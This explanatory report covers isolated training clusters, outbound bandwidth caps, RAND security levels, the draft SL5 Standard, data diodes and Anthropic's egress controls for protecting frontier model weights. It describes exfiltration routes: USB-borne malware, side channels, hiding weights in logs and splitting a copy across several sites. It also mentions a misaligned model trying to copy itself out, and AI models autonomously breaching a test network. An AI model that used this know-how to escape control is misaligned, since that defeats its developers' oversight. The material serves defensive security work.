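# Isolated training clusters and the working needs of frontier AI training

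## What a training run needs and why developers consider isolating it

An isolated, or air-gapped, training cluster is a collection of AI accelerators (chips specialised for machine-learning arithmetic), with their storage and internal network, that has no connection to any outside network. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have worked on isolated networks for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly have not. Their engineers reach the training machines over a network and may be in another city. A milder arrangement, called an outbound limit, keeps a connection but physically caps how much data can leave per second. Both arrangements are mainly meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights.

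### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short description, called the architecture, of how to combine them with an input. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the model's outputs are good. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes, and RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, put the frontier models of the time in the terabyte range. The architecture is much harder to guard than the weights because an engineer can memorise it.

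Copying weights costs far less than making them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief therefore doesn't have to collect data, do the research or pay for training, and needs only some computing power and the model's architecture, which may be deducible from the structure of the weights. The thief can also run the model without the monitoring and restrictions of the developer's public service, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

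A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the training state at one moment of a run. Large runs occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Components fail during that time, and engineers then restart from the last checkpoint instead of from the beginning. The training state includes running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight, so a checkpoint is often several times the size of the weights alone. A run can leave many checkpoints on disk, and one from its last days is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. RAND lists extra, less well protected copies of sensitive data as a separate route to theft.

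Work on a frontier model begins with data preparation. Engineers gather text, code, images and other material from the web and commercial suppliers, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and convert the rest into tokens. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch the software adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The accelerators must combine their results at every step, which requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, but all of this traffic can stay inside the cluster. Once the prepared data is on local storage, pretraining needs little from outside until something breaks.

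Reinforcement learning is less self-contained. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores these attempts (called rollouts), and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. The tasks may involve running code, using a browser or operating other software, and each needs an environment for the model to act in. The real internet is sometimes the easiest environment to supply, but an isolated cluster rules it out.

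In evaluation, developers test checkpoints for ability and safety, sometimes with outside testers. Serving, the last stage, means answering customers' requests. These stages don't follow a strict order. Developers also evaluate models in the middle of a run, use one model's outputs as training data for the next, and try out ideas in smaller experiments throughout. RAND divided the work by setting instead of by stage, and considered five in which weights need protection: training, research on large trained models, a developer's internal use, public service, and installation at another organisation. Only the last two must be accessible to outsiders, so a developer could in principle isolate the other three and still have a business.

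### What crosses the edge of a cluster

A training run needs data, code, parts and people to enter the cluster. Data is the bulkiest of these. RAND noted a rumour that GPT-4's training set came to more than ten terabytes, and collections of images and video can be far larger. Some data arrives after the run starts, because developers keep adding tasks for reinforcement learning. Code takes up little space but changes constantly. It includes the training program, the open-source libraries it uses, drivers, security patches, and the fixes that engineers write when a run goes wrong. The parts include replacement accelerators, drives, cables and power supplies, many of which contain small programs of their own. Technicians have to enter to swap the parts, and if no remote connection exists, so does every engineer and researcher who wants to type a command.

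The smallest outbound flow is metrics, such as the prediction error at each step and the temperature of each machine. Model outputs also leave the cluster when researchers want to read rollouts or test transcripts at their own desks. Finished weights leave when the developer wants to serve the model from somewhere else, which happens rarely but involves terabytes at a time. Discarded hardware is easy to overlook, but a failed drive may still hold part of a checkpoint when it leaves.

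Inbound and outbound flows carry different risks. What goes in can't remove the weights by itself, but it can give an attacker the means to do so. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to attack a developer's weights includes tampering with outside code that the developer builds on, compromising suppliers' equipment, and planting portable devices on the premises. A theft is completed when the weights leave. Legitimate outbound transfers are small, apart from weights, checkpoints and, at times, large batches of model outputs. A limit on outbound bandwidth relies on this difference in size. Two terabytes would take under three minutes to cross a link of 100 gigabits per second, but about six months at one megabit per second.

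A developer could cap its outbound traffic very tightly and still lose its best ideas, because someone could describe them to an outsider. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, found that many of these fit into a brief conversation or a short written description.

### RAND's security levels

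How much protection makes sense depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 study sorted attacks into five classes by the skill, staff, time and money behind them, and defined a security level for each. Developers and their critics widely use these levels, usually abbreviated SL1 to SL5. The resources listed below are upper bounds for a single operation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

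| Level | Attack that the level should stop | Resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
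| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND assumed that the SL5 attacker has a large budget, expertise years ahead of anything public, access and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades, and state powers such as intercepting communications. Its thousand specialists include people who recruit insiders and people who get into buildings. A leading state can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, whereas SL5 covers the handful of operations it cares about most. RAND says that a system at a lower level can "likely" thwart its attackers, but only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" be claimed to thwart most of them.

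The scheme requires isolation only near the top. SL3 is largely good corporate security, applied more strictly than at most companies, with fewer people and programs allowed access to the weights. At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and calls for hardware that limits the output rate. At SL5, all weights except those in production use are kept on a completely isolated network. Security there takes priority over keeping the system running, so engineers may not plug in an outside device even to debug a critical fault. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. It also considered off-the-shelf products insufficient to defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. An industry task force has since drafted a specification for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026)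 includes a developer close to automating its own AI research as a primary use case.

These levels rest on judgement rather than measurement. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who largely agreed about the bottom of the scale but not about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scheme gives estimates of what a developer would have to do to stop a particular kind of attacker, but leaves open which attackers to defend against and so which level a given model needs.

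### Why a physical barrier appeals

Most of what protects a connected cluster is software. Firewalls filter traffic, login systems control who can read files, and encryption keeps eavesdroppers out. Like other software, these programs have flaws. RAND gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of the protocol that secures most internet traffic, in which people reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years. Capable attackers often know of a flaw years before anyone reports it, so a developer has to assume that someone can already get past some of its defences.

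Physically disconnecting a cluster from outside networks makes its software flaws less useful for stealing the weights. An attacker who has taken over every machine in the cluster can read the weights but has no network path for sending them out, so someone has to carry them out or find a more unusual channel. A limit on the outbound data rate works in a similar way if it comes from the physical properties of the link rather than a setting. Even an attacker who controls the software at both ends can't make the data leave any faster. The defender therefore doesn't need flawless software to stop a bulk transfer. The same barrier also works against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out.

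AI has made this argument more pressing, because it finds software flaws quickly and cheaply. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for practice attacks). AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research division. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, a very small sum compared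 with the billion dollars of RAND's top attacker.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team monitored it, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' stronger protections for stored credentials was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. A frontier developer with an alert security team should be a harder target, but the test does not show how much harder.

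The router mistake weakens the result, but it supports the case for isolation just as much. Specialists built Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture, yet a wrong setting still opened a way past the outer defences. An isolated network has no outside connection to misconfigure. Isolation would not have prevented the rest of the attack, however. An intruder who got into an isolated network through a bribed employee or an infected update could still move between machines as far as their software allowed.

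Intruders do get into isolated networks. RAND lists such networks among the things attackers can reach, and the best-known case is Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 after reaching machines with no internet connection, probably on USB drives. A defender who isolates a cluster relies less on network software and more on the people, parts and files that cross the boundary. Isolation also makes ordinary maintenance harder. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, NCSC head Richard Horne said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Most large clusters run Linux. A connected cluster can download such patches as they appear, but the operators of an isolated one have to check each patch before bringing it in, or leave the flaw unpatched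 and rely on the isolation to keep attackers out.

Isolation looks like a reasonable trade-off for a data centre that only serves a finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, and concludes that organisations could build them today with proven technologies. In training, by contrast, the software changes from day to day, new data keeps arriving, and staff want to inspect the run. RAND's experts argued heatedly in 2024 over outbound limits in particular. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm that work. Whether isolation suits training depends on which of a run's needs a developer can still meet behind the barrier, how much slower the work becomes, and whether competing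 companies will accept these constraints.

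## How isolated networks and weight enclaves are laid out

A developer can guard the network around its weights in three main ways. It can monitor the cluster's outbound traffic, cap that traffic with hardware, or disconnect the cluster entirely. RAND's requirements for SL3, SL4 and SL5 roughly follow this order.

### Three designs in order of strictness

In a monitored cluster, staff and customers can use the model over a network but cannot open the weight files directly. At SL3, RAND wants developers to keep the weights in a few centrally managed places and let people use them only through software that the security team has reviewed. For a public service, that software might accept and return text. For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), researchers might get one function that runs an input through the model and another that passes correction signals back. Automated tools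 scan for odd traffic, such as a jump in volume, a very long connection or output unreadable to humans, and staff check a sample by hand.

This only works if the reviewers foresee every misuse. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a thief can call it repeatedly to extract the whole model. RAND warns that letting engineers choose their own loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) could leak weights in a similar way. Many popular tools for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, need full access to the weights and so wouldn't pass the review. An attacker skilled enough to break in may also be able to switch off the monitoring.

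A capped zone limits how fast data can leave it, and relies less on foresight. RAND's SL4 version puts the weights in a protected area, which can be one server or a whole data centre, and enforces the limit with hardware, such as cables that can't carry more. The cap applies to the total across all connections, since a thief could otherwise combine several slow ones. Each connection runs through a simple special-purpose chip that passes only a few kinds of request and can't run arbitrary programs. Staff also remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts and block the USB ports. RAND doubted that an ordinary cloud service could offer this, which is a problem for developers that rent their clusters.

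An isolated network has no outside connection to cap. Data comes in on physical media or over a one-way link, and people work on the network in person. RAND allows a small version as early as SL3, in which up to 50 approved people may run any code on the weights using a disconnected computer in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. Isolation can therefore give researchers more freedom inside the room, although RAND expected this arrangement to cost more and be harder to scale than reviewed software.

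Operators also have to keep checking that an isolated network really is isolated. Many classified networks run a program that constantly tries to contact an address on the internet and raises an alarm if it succeeds. One expert told RAND that unintended contact happened about 300 times a year on such networks.

### Who wrote the SL5 Standard

The most detailed public design for an isolated AI network is the SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, which Lisa Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Thiergart (2025) put the group at around 40 people in *Security*, a talk from that May. The standard mentions a technical track of 100, with engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's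 chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but don't imply that they endorse the contents.

Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft that covers only measures with long lead times, such as constructing buildings, getting security features into future chips and setting up a vetting programme. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, so it lists only additions and changes to that catalogue. It doesn't contain enough to build a complete SL5 facility, and it has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models.

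In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, wrote that no existing site could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations. The essay proposes small government-backed pilot sites that would run finished models but not pretrain new ones. The task force has started on something more modest. According to a staff profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, it is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists the SL5 overlay in its agenda for a July workshop, alongside two other forthcoming specifications: an SL3 standard from RAND and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

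### An enclave inside an isolated network

The SL5 Standard puts a capped zone inside an isolated network. The outer part, called the SL5 Network, is where a developer builds, trains and internally uses its models. It has no connection to any external network, but it can include several data centres and an office in, say, San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. "Air-gapped" here means cut off from everyone else's networks, so a researcher may still be hundreds of miles from the accelerators.

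Every place with access to the network must be a Red Zone, a secure area modelled on the rooms where American agencies handle classified intelligence. Red Zones have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, normally no windows, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Only staff at the highest of five vetting levels may go in unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, these rules require a researcher at a terminal in the San Francisco office to have either the top vetting level or an escort for the whole working day.

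The Weight Enclaves are inside the SL5 Network. They hold covered models and every system that reads those models' weights directly. The draft uses "covered models" to mean those that a developer has decided need SL5 protection.

| | Weight enclave | Wider isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, inference (running a model to get outputs), fine-tuning and interpretability on covered models | Writing and testing code, experiments that AI models run, lower-risk models |
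| Code | Only tested, signed code | Code without full human review, in confined environments |
| Place | One facility | Several facilities, including offices |
| Way out | Physically capped link to the wider network | No connection to outside networks |

Researchers, and increasingly AI models, write large amounts of code that they run once and throw away. With a single zone, all of this code would run next to the weights, and the developer would have to either review every line as though a foreign intelligence service might have written it or accept the risk. With two zones, the throwaway code can run where it has no direct access to the weights. This works well for experiments that train small models from scratch, but it helps much less when an experiment needs the frontier model itself. How many experiments need it depends partly on where the developer sets the threshold for a covered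 model.

### The path of data, code and results

Suppose a developer buys a set of programming problems for reinforcement learning. The files first arrive in a staging area, physically separate from all internal systems, and stay there until they pass screening for poisoned or manipulative content. They then cross into the wider isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues require that nobody can bypass the screening, but they don't specify equipment for this crossing. A one-way link would suit it. Staff can turn the problems into training tasks in the wider network because this work doesn't require the weights. The final step into the enclave is comparatively easy because the bandwidth cap applies only to outbound traffic. The data travels encrypted and the accelerators decrypt it internally, so an attacker who controls the ordinary server around them can't read it.

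Suppose an engineer finds a bug in the program that grades the model's answers. The engineer writes a fix in the wider network and tests it there on a lower-risk model. If the fix needs a new open-source library, the library must go through the staging area like any other file from outside. The developer then tests and signs the finished code and sends it into the enclave, where the accelerators check the signature before running anything. The draft bans interactive coding environments inside the enclave, so nobody can try out a quick correction there.

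Once training resumes, the model attempts the problems and the grader scores the rollouts, all inside the enclave. A researcher who wants to check the model's progress has to get results out through the capped link. Software in the enclave can shrink these results first by averaging scores, picking out a few examples or removing the model's written reasoning. But safety researchers often read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and if it is removed, they have to read it inside the enclave. For automated research, Thiergart and colleagues suggest letting the covered model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model in the wider network carries out. This saves a lot of bandwidth, but the weaker model's work then limits the quality of the experiment.

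The researcher reads the results at a terminal in the wider network. The draft prohibits external connections and describes no procedure for taking results out of that network. Developers will need one, if only to publish safety evaluations or report a fault to a supplier. In RAND's version, transfers should be rare, and several people review each one. The data goes on encrypted, low-capacity media that are easy to destroy, such as optical discs.

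Serving customers is a bigger problem. The SL5 Network contains no publicly accessible systems, so a model that the public uses has to run somewhere else, under different protection. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research inside the company, which might justify keeping the best model on the isolated network. A company that still depends on customers' payments would have to decide which of its models it can afford to keep there.

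### How a one-way link works

A one-way link, or data diode, is a connection that physically can't carry a signal backwards. The usual kind uses optical fibre, with a light source on the sending side, a detector on the receiving side, and no working light path back. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but only through software.

The hardware can be very simple. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built a diode from about $70 of parts, whereas some commercial products cost more than $100,000. They used two boxes that convert ordinary network cable to fibre and ran a fibre from the transmit port of one to the receive port of the other. The sending box only works if it detects an incoming signal, so they used a splitter to feed some of its own light back to it. They covered the receiving box's transmit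 port with electrical tape.

The direction of a diode determines what it protects. A diode pointing into a network keeps secrets in, because data can enter but can't leave by that route. This corresponds to a formal rule called the Bell–LaPadula model. If the diode points outwards, operators can monitor a system from outside, but nobody can reach in to tamper with it. This corresponds to the Biba model, and nuclear plants use diodes this way to protect their safety systems. An outward diode doesn't keep weights secret, but RAND does use diodes at SL4 to send monitoring logs to a separate isolated network, where an intruder can't edit them afterwards. The boundary of a Weight Enclave has to carry requests in and answers out, which a single diode can't do, so the SL5 Standard relies on the cap instead.

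Most network software can't use a diode directly. TCP, the standard protocol for reliable transfers, begins with a three-message exchange in which each computer confirms that it can receive messages from the other. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends whatever goes missing. Over a one-way link, the first reply never arrives, so the connection never opens. The usual remedy is to place a proxy, a program that stands in for the distant computer, on each side. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes how the proxy on the sending side completes the opening exchange in the receiver's place, acknowledges the data and passes it to the link. A second proxy on the far side delivers the data to its destination.

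Replies still can't cross the link between the proxies, so software there generally uses UDP, a simpler protocol that sends packets without waiting for an answer. Even looking up the receiver's hardware address normally takes a reply, so Story and den Besten entered it by hand. Because the sender gets no confirmation that packets arrived, it can limit its speed, send everything more than once, or add error-correcting packets from which the receiver can reconstruct missing ones. The receiver can check that the file is intact using a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, but can't report the result back over the link.

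When Story and den Besten used netcat, a basic tool with none of these precautions, only 93.89 per cent of transfers succeeded. Almost all the lost packets had reached the receiving computer, but its software was too slow to process them. Sending more slowly didn't always help and sometimes made transfers less reliable. Two other open-source programs also failed sometimes, but became reliable once the researchers changed the default settings. The tests used gigabit equipment and small desktop computers. A training cluster would need much faster links, and receiving machines that could keep up with them.

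The largest change for the people inside is that they can no longer fetch anything. Programmers usually download a library and everything it depends on with a command, which requires two-way communication with a server. A diode prevents this, so someone outside has to work out what the insiders will need and send all of it through, or send a complete copy of the library collection at regular intervals.

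A diode controls only the direction of traffic, so a malicious file passes through as easily as a useful one. Governments therefore combine diodes with other equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists content filters and diodes among the common parts of a cross-domain solution, the usual name for a controlled crossing between networks of different sensitivity. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, advises operators to monitor the volume of data crossing a diode, because a sudden change may indicate an attack. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), the NCSC warns against treating such a crossing as a single appliance that eliminates the risk.

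### How the layout differs from RAND's

RAND expected its isolated network at SL5 to house training and any research that reads the weights directly. As an alternative, it suggested that developers could store weights in a new kind of hardware security module. Banks and certificate authorities already use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store a secret key and perform operations with it but never reveal it. RAND imagined a version for AI that would hold a model's weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, with no function for reading the weights out. It expected developers to use these devices for models in service, but knew of no working example.

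The SL5 Standard builds on the isolated network and borrows some of the module's features for the accelerators inside the enclave. The accelerators must block the surrounding server from accessing their memory, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and that commercial products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. They advise developers to negotiate with chipmakers early, because these features must be designed in before manufacture.

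The draft is stricter than RAND's report in some places and looser in others. RAND would have allowed a few external connections for critical production systems, which the draft forbids. But RAND wanted people to do all other work with the isolated network locally and in person, while the draft lets them work from a distant secure office. RAND also capped what could leave the isolated network as a whole at 50 gigabytes a month by any means, including paper. The draft instead caps what can leave the enclave and lets the developer set the figure. Capping the enclave instead of the whole network makes daily research much easier, because results can circulate freely once they are in the wider network, but it also means that more people and more unreviewed code handle the model's outputs.

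RAND dealt only with theft of the weights. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research ideas, software, training inputs and model outputs, and to prevent sabotage. A rival could use a large collection of outputs to train an imitation of the model, and the main barrier protecting those outputs is the edge of the wider network.

### What isolation leaves exposed

The remaining routes to the weights are objects, stray signals and people. An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can build in a way around every later defence, and the inspections and electrical tests in the SL5 Standard can miss a well-hidden change. Removable media are a proven way in and out. RAND cites a count by the security company ESET of 17 malware frameworks in 15 years that used USB devices to reach isolated networks, all probably built by states. Electronic equipment also leaks information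 about its data through radio waves, sound and small changes in power use. Most experts think these signals are too slow to carry a full set of weights, but they can give away an encryption key. The draft standard therefore requires shielded racks in the enclave that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Insiders are harder to guard against. An employee may be able to bring in a device, approve a bad transfer or sign malicious code. Requiring two people to be present forces a spy to recruit or deceive a second person. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

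## How low an outbound limit must be

The SL5 Standard requires a physical limit on the data leaving a weight enclave but lets the developer choose the limit. A suitable limit depends on how large a copy of the weights a thief would need and how long the developer wants the theft to take. It also can't be lower than the outbound traffic the developer's own work requires.

### The time to copy a model

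Let S be the size in bits of the smallest useful copy of a model, and B the outbound limit in bits per second. A thief who takes over the whole link needs T seconds to get the copy out:

T = S / B

Compression lowers S, so a developer should estimate the smallest version still worth stealing rather than measure the file on disk.

A one-terabyte copy contains 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of an ordinary office network, sending it out takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so making the theft take a year requires a limit of about 250 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of an early home broadband line.

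| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Data per day | Text, at 17 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit/s | 2.2 hours | 10.8 terabytes | 59 million tokens/s |
| 100 megabits/s | 22 hours | 1.1 terabytes | 5.9 million tokens/s |
| 10 megabits/s | 9 days | 108 gigabytes | 590,000 tokens/s |
| 1 megabit/s | 93 days | 10.8 gigabytes | 59,000 tokens/s |
| 250 kilobits/s | 1 year | 2.7 gigabytes | 15,000 tokens/s |

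RAND's SL5 cap of 50 gigabytes a month averages about 150 kilobits per second, at which a terabyte takes 20 months.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt made an early public case for outbound limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Greenblatt pointed out that most secrets, such as source code or a dissident's emails, are small, whereas model weights are very large files.

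Small files need a lower limit under the same formula. Developers often adapt a model by training a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that modifies a much larger model. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, put the usual size of a LoRA at 10 to 200 megabytes. At 250 kilobits per second, a 100-megabyte LoRA gets out in under an hour. If the large model is public, or the thief already has it, the thief needs only the LoRA.

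The right length for T depends on what else protects the weights. If the security team can reliably spot a theft and cut the link within a day, a limit of 10 megabits per second, which gives a T of nine days, may be enough. If the limit has to work even when nobody notices the theft, T should be about as long as the model remains worth stealing. A year is a reasonable guess for that.

A careful thief will also be slower than the formula implies. Rinberg and colleagues note that taking more data makes discovery more likely, so a thief who wants to avoid detection has to go slower. Using the whole link would also crowd out legitimate traffic, and a reader of their article remarked that someone would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. If the thief has to leave room for L bits per second of legitimate traffic, only B − L is available, and the copying time becomes S / (B − L).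 With a 250-kilobit limit and 200 kilobits of normal use, a terabyte takes five years. With only 50 kilobits of normal use, it takes about 15 months. Unused capacity therefore weakens the protection, and a limit set for the busiest hour of the week leaves plenty of capacity unused at night.

### What fits under the limit

Text is the main thing a model has to send out. Rinberg and colleagues count a typical answer of 1,083 tokens as roughly 18,000 bits, or about 17 bits per token. Seventeen bits can identify any entry in a list of 131,072, about the size of a modern model's vocabulary. The sender transmits each token's number, and the receiver looks up the text.

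At 17 bits per token, 250 kilobits per second carries roughly 15,000 tokens per second, or 1.3 billion a day. No group of human readers could get through that much, but 300 AI agents (models that work on a task over many steps) would fill the link if each wrote 50 tokens per second without a break. Most of the code that a covered model writes runs outside the enclave, so each command an agent issues has to cross the boundary.

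Figures for real use are scarce. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 20 people working on AI safety produced about 5 gigabytes of outbound traffic a week through their agents and other model calls. The 250-kilobit link carries about 19 gigabytes a week, enough for around 75 such people if they spread their work evenly over day and night. A thousand of them would produce 250 gigabytes a week and need at least 3.3 megabits per second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in four weeks. Some of this traffic is probably formatting that a developer could strip out, because many interfaces wrap every few tokens in a separate message. But frontier developers increasingly run agents that no human is watching, and the number of these agents depends on computing power rather than staff.

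Serving the public takes far more outbound traffic. Since the limit can't be lower than the legitimate traffic, the longest delay it can guarantee is S / L. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size, so a limit on that service would delay a thief by only about a day. Their traffic estimate looks too low, because they convert a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, into 500 gigabytes at two bytes per token. The correct product is two terabytes, which raises their figure for OpenAI to about four terabytes a day. But models may also be larger than they assume. A reader replying to the article put both the daily output of a data centre and the size of a model at 1 to 10 terabytes, which again gives a delay of around a day. Limits this loose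 can help an alert security team, but they aren't a substitute for one. The SL5 Network avoids the problem by not serving the public.

### Metrics and logs

Training statistics need very little bandwidth. Sending a thousand four-byte numbers every ten seconds, including the prediction error, takes about 3 kilobits per second. Hardware readings need more. If a cluster has 10,000 accelerators and each reports ten four-byte numbers every second, such as temperature, power and memory errors, the readings take 3.2 megabits per second, about 13 times the 250-kilobit limit. If each accelerator also writes one 200-byte log line every second, the logs take another 16 megabits per second.

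Operators can deal with this by keeping the raw readings inside the enclave and sending out only averages, extremes and alarms. Engineers can go in to search the full logs when something breaks. Sending the logs through a one-way link doesn't get around the limit, because an attacker who controls a machine in the enclave can write pieces of the weights into its log. The developer has to either count log traffic towards the cap or protect the machine that receives the logs as strictly as the enclave.

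### Why inbound volume is not the constraint

Because the cap applies only to outbound traffic, a developer can load ten terabytes of training data over a 100-gigabit link in under 15 minutes without shortening T. Agents benefit too, because they read much more than they write. In the figures from Rinberg and colleagues, inbound traffic was about 20 times outbound. A model in the enclave can read whole code libraries and long test results at full speed, as long as its replies are short.

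A low outbound limit can also slow inbound data, because the acknowledgements that TCP requires count as outbound traffic. The receiver usually sends one acknowledgement for every two full packets. If each is minimum-sized, the acknowledgements use about one thirty-sixth as much capacity as the data. A 250-kilobit-per-second outbound channel can then support only about 9 megabits per second inbound, even if it carries nothing else, and ten terabytes would take more than three months to arrive. Bulk data should therefore enter over a separate one-way link. The work of checking incoming data still slows it down, and takes the same effort however fast the link is.

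### Compressing the legitimate traffic

A developer can also reduce L by compressing outbound text. Greenblatt's proposal relied on text being more compressible than weights, and Rinberg and colleagues tested how far text can be compressed. Their main method uses a small language model to predict each next token. Encoding a token to which the model assigned probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 90 per cent takes about 0.15 bits and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. The receiver runs the same model to get the same predictions and recovers the text exactly.

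A general-purpose model with 7 billion weights compressed real chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size. Adding LoRAs trained on particular subjects reduced this to 9 per cent. By comparison, gzip, a standard compression program, reduces Wikipedia articles to about 33 per cent. The team estimates that the best version would extend one day of protection to about ten days.

Larger savings require changing the text. When Rinberg and colleagues told a model to rewrite its answers to maths and programming problems as briefly as possible, the compressed result came to about 3 per cent of the original. Their most extreme scheme sends only ten bits per answer. A weaker model outside the boundary attempts the problem, puts ten yes-or-no questions to the stronger model inside, and then revises its answer. The questions don't have to cross the link, because the inner side can run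 a copy of the weaker model to work out what it would ask. The scheme solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems the weaker model had got wrong on its own in easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent in harder ones. The researchers say it isn't ready for production.

Compression improves security only if the operator then lowers the limit. Otherwise, the thief can use the freed capacity. The compression software also has to run inside the boundary, which means more code to review and sign. For internal research, the exact methods are probably better, since a programmer needs the code that the model actually wrote.

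### Anthropic's outbound controls

Anthropic announced outbound limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its own protection standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the limits were among more than 100 new security controls. Most of the controls it highlighted followed established practice at other security-conscious organisations, but the company called outbound limits more unusual and experimental. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic.

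Anthropic called these controls preliminary. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. This is the less demanding of the two goals, since T only has to be longer than the time detection takes. Anthropic also said that it might eventually have to confine weights to isolated networks, and that the limits were helping it prepare for that.

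The early benefits were more about knowledge than speed. In its announcement, Anthropic said that introducing the limits had forced it to understand and govern how data left its internal systems, which also helped its detection and response. Any developer would have to do the same, because tightening a limit safely requires knowing what the link carries. Anthropic still had work to do on exceptions to its controls, including ways to bypass them, and exempting even one busy service can undo a low limit everywhere else.

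Later descriptions are more modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists bandwidth controls first among ten notable measures and says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights more time-consuming and easier to detect. It gives no figure for the limit, and the description would fit a wide range of limits. Copying three terabytes takes 6.7 hours at 1 gigabit per second and four weeks at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic serves its main models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a thief can reach copies at several sites and take a different part from each, B in the formula is the sum of those sites' limits.

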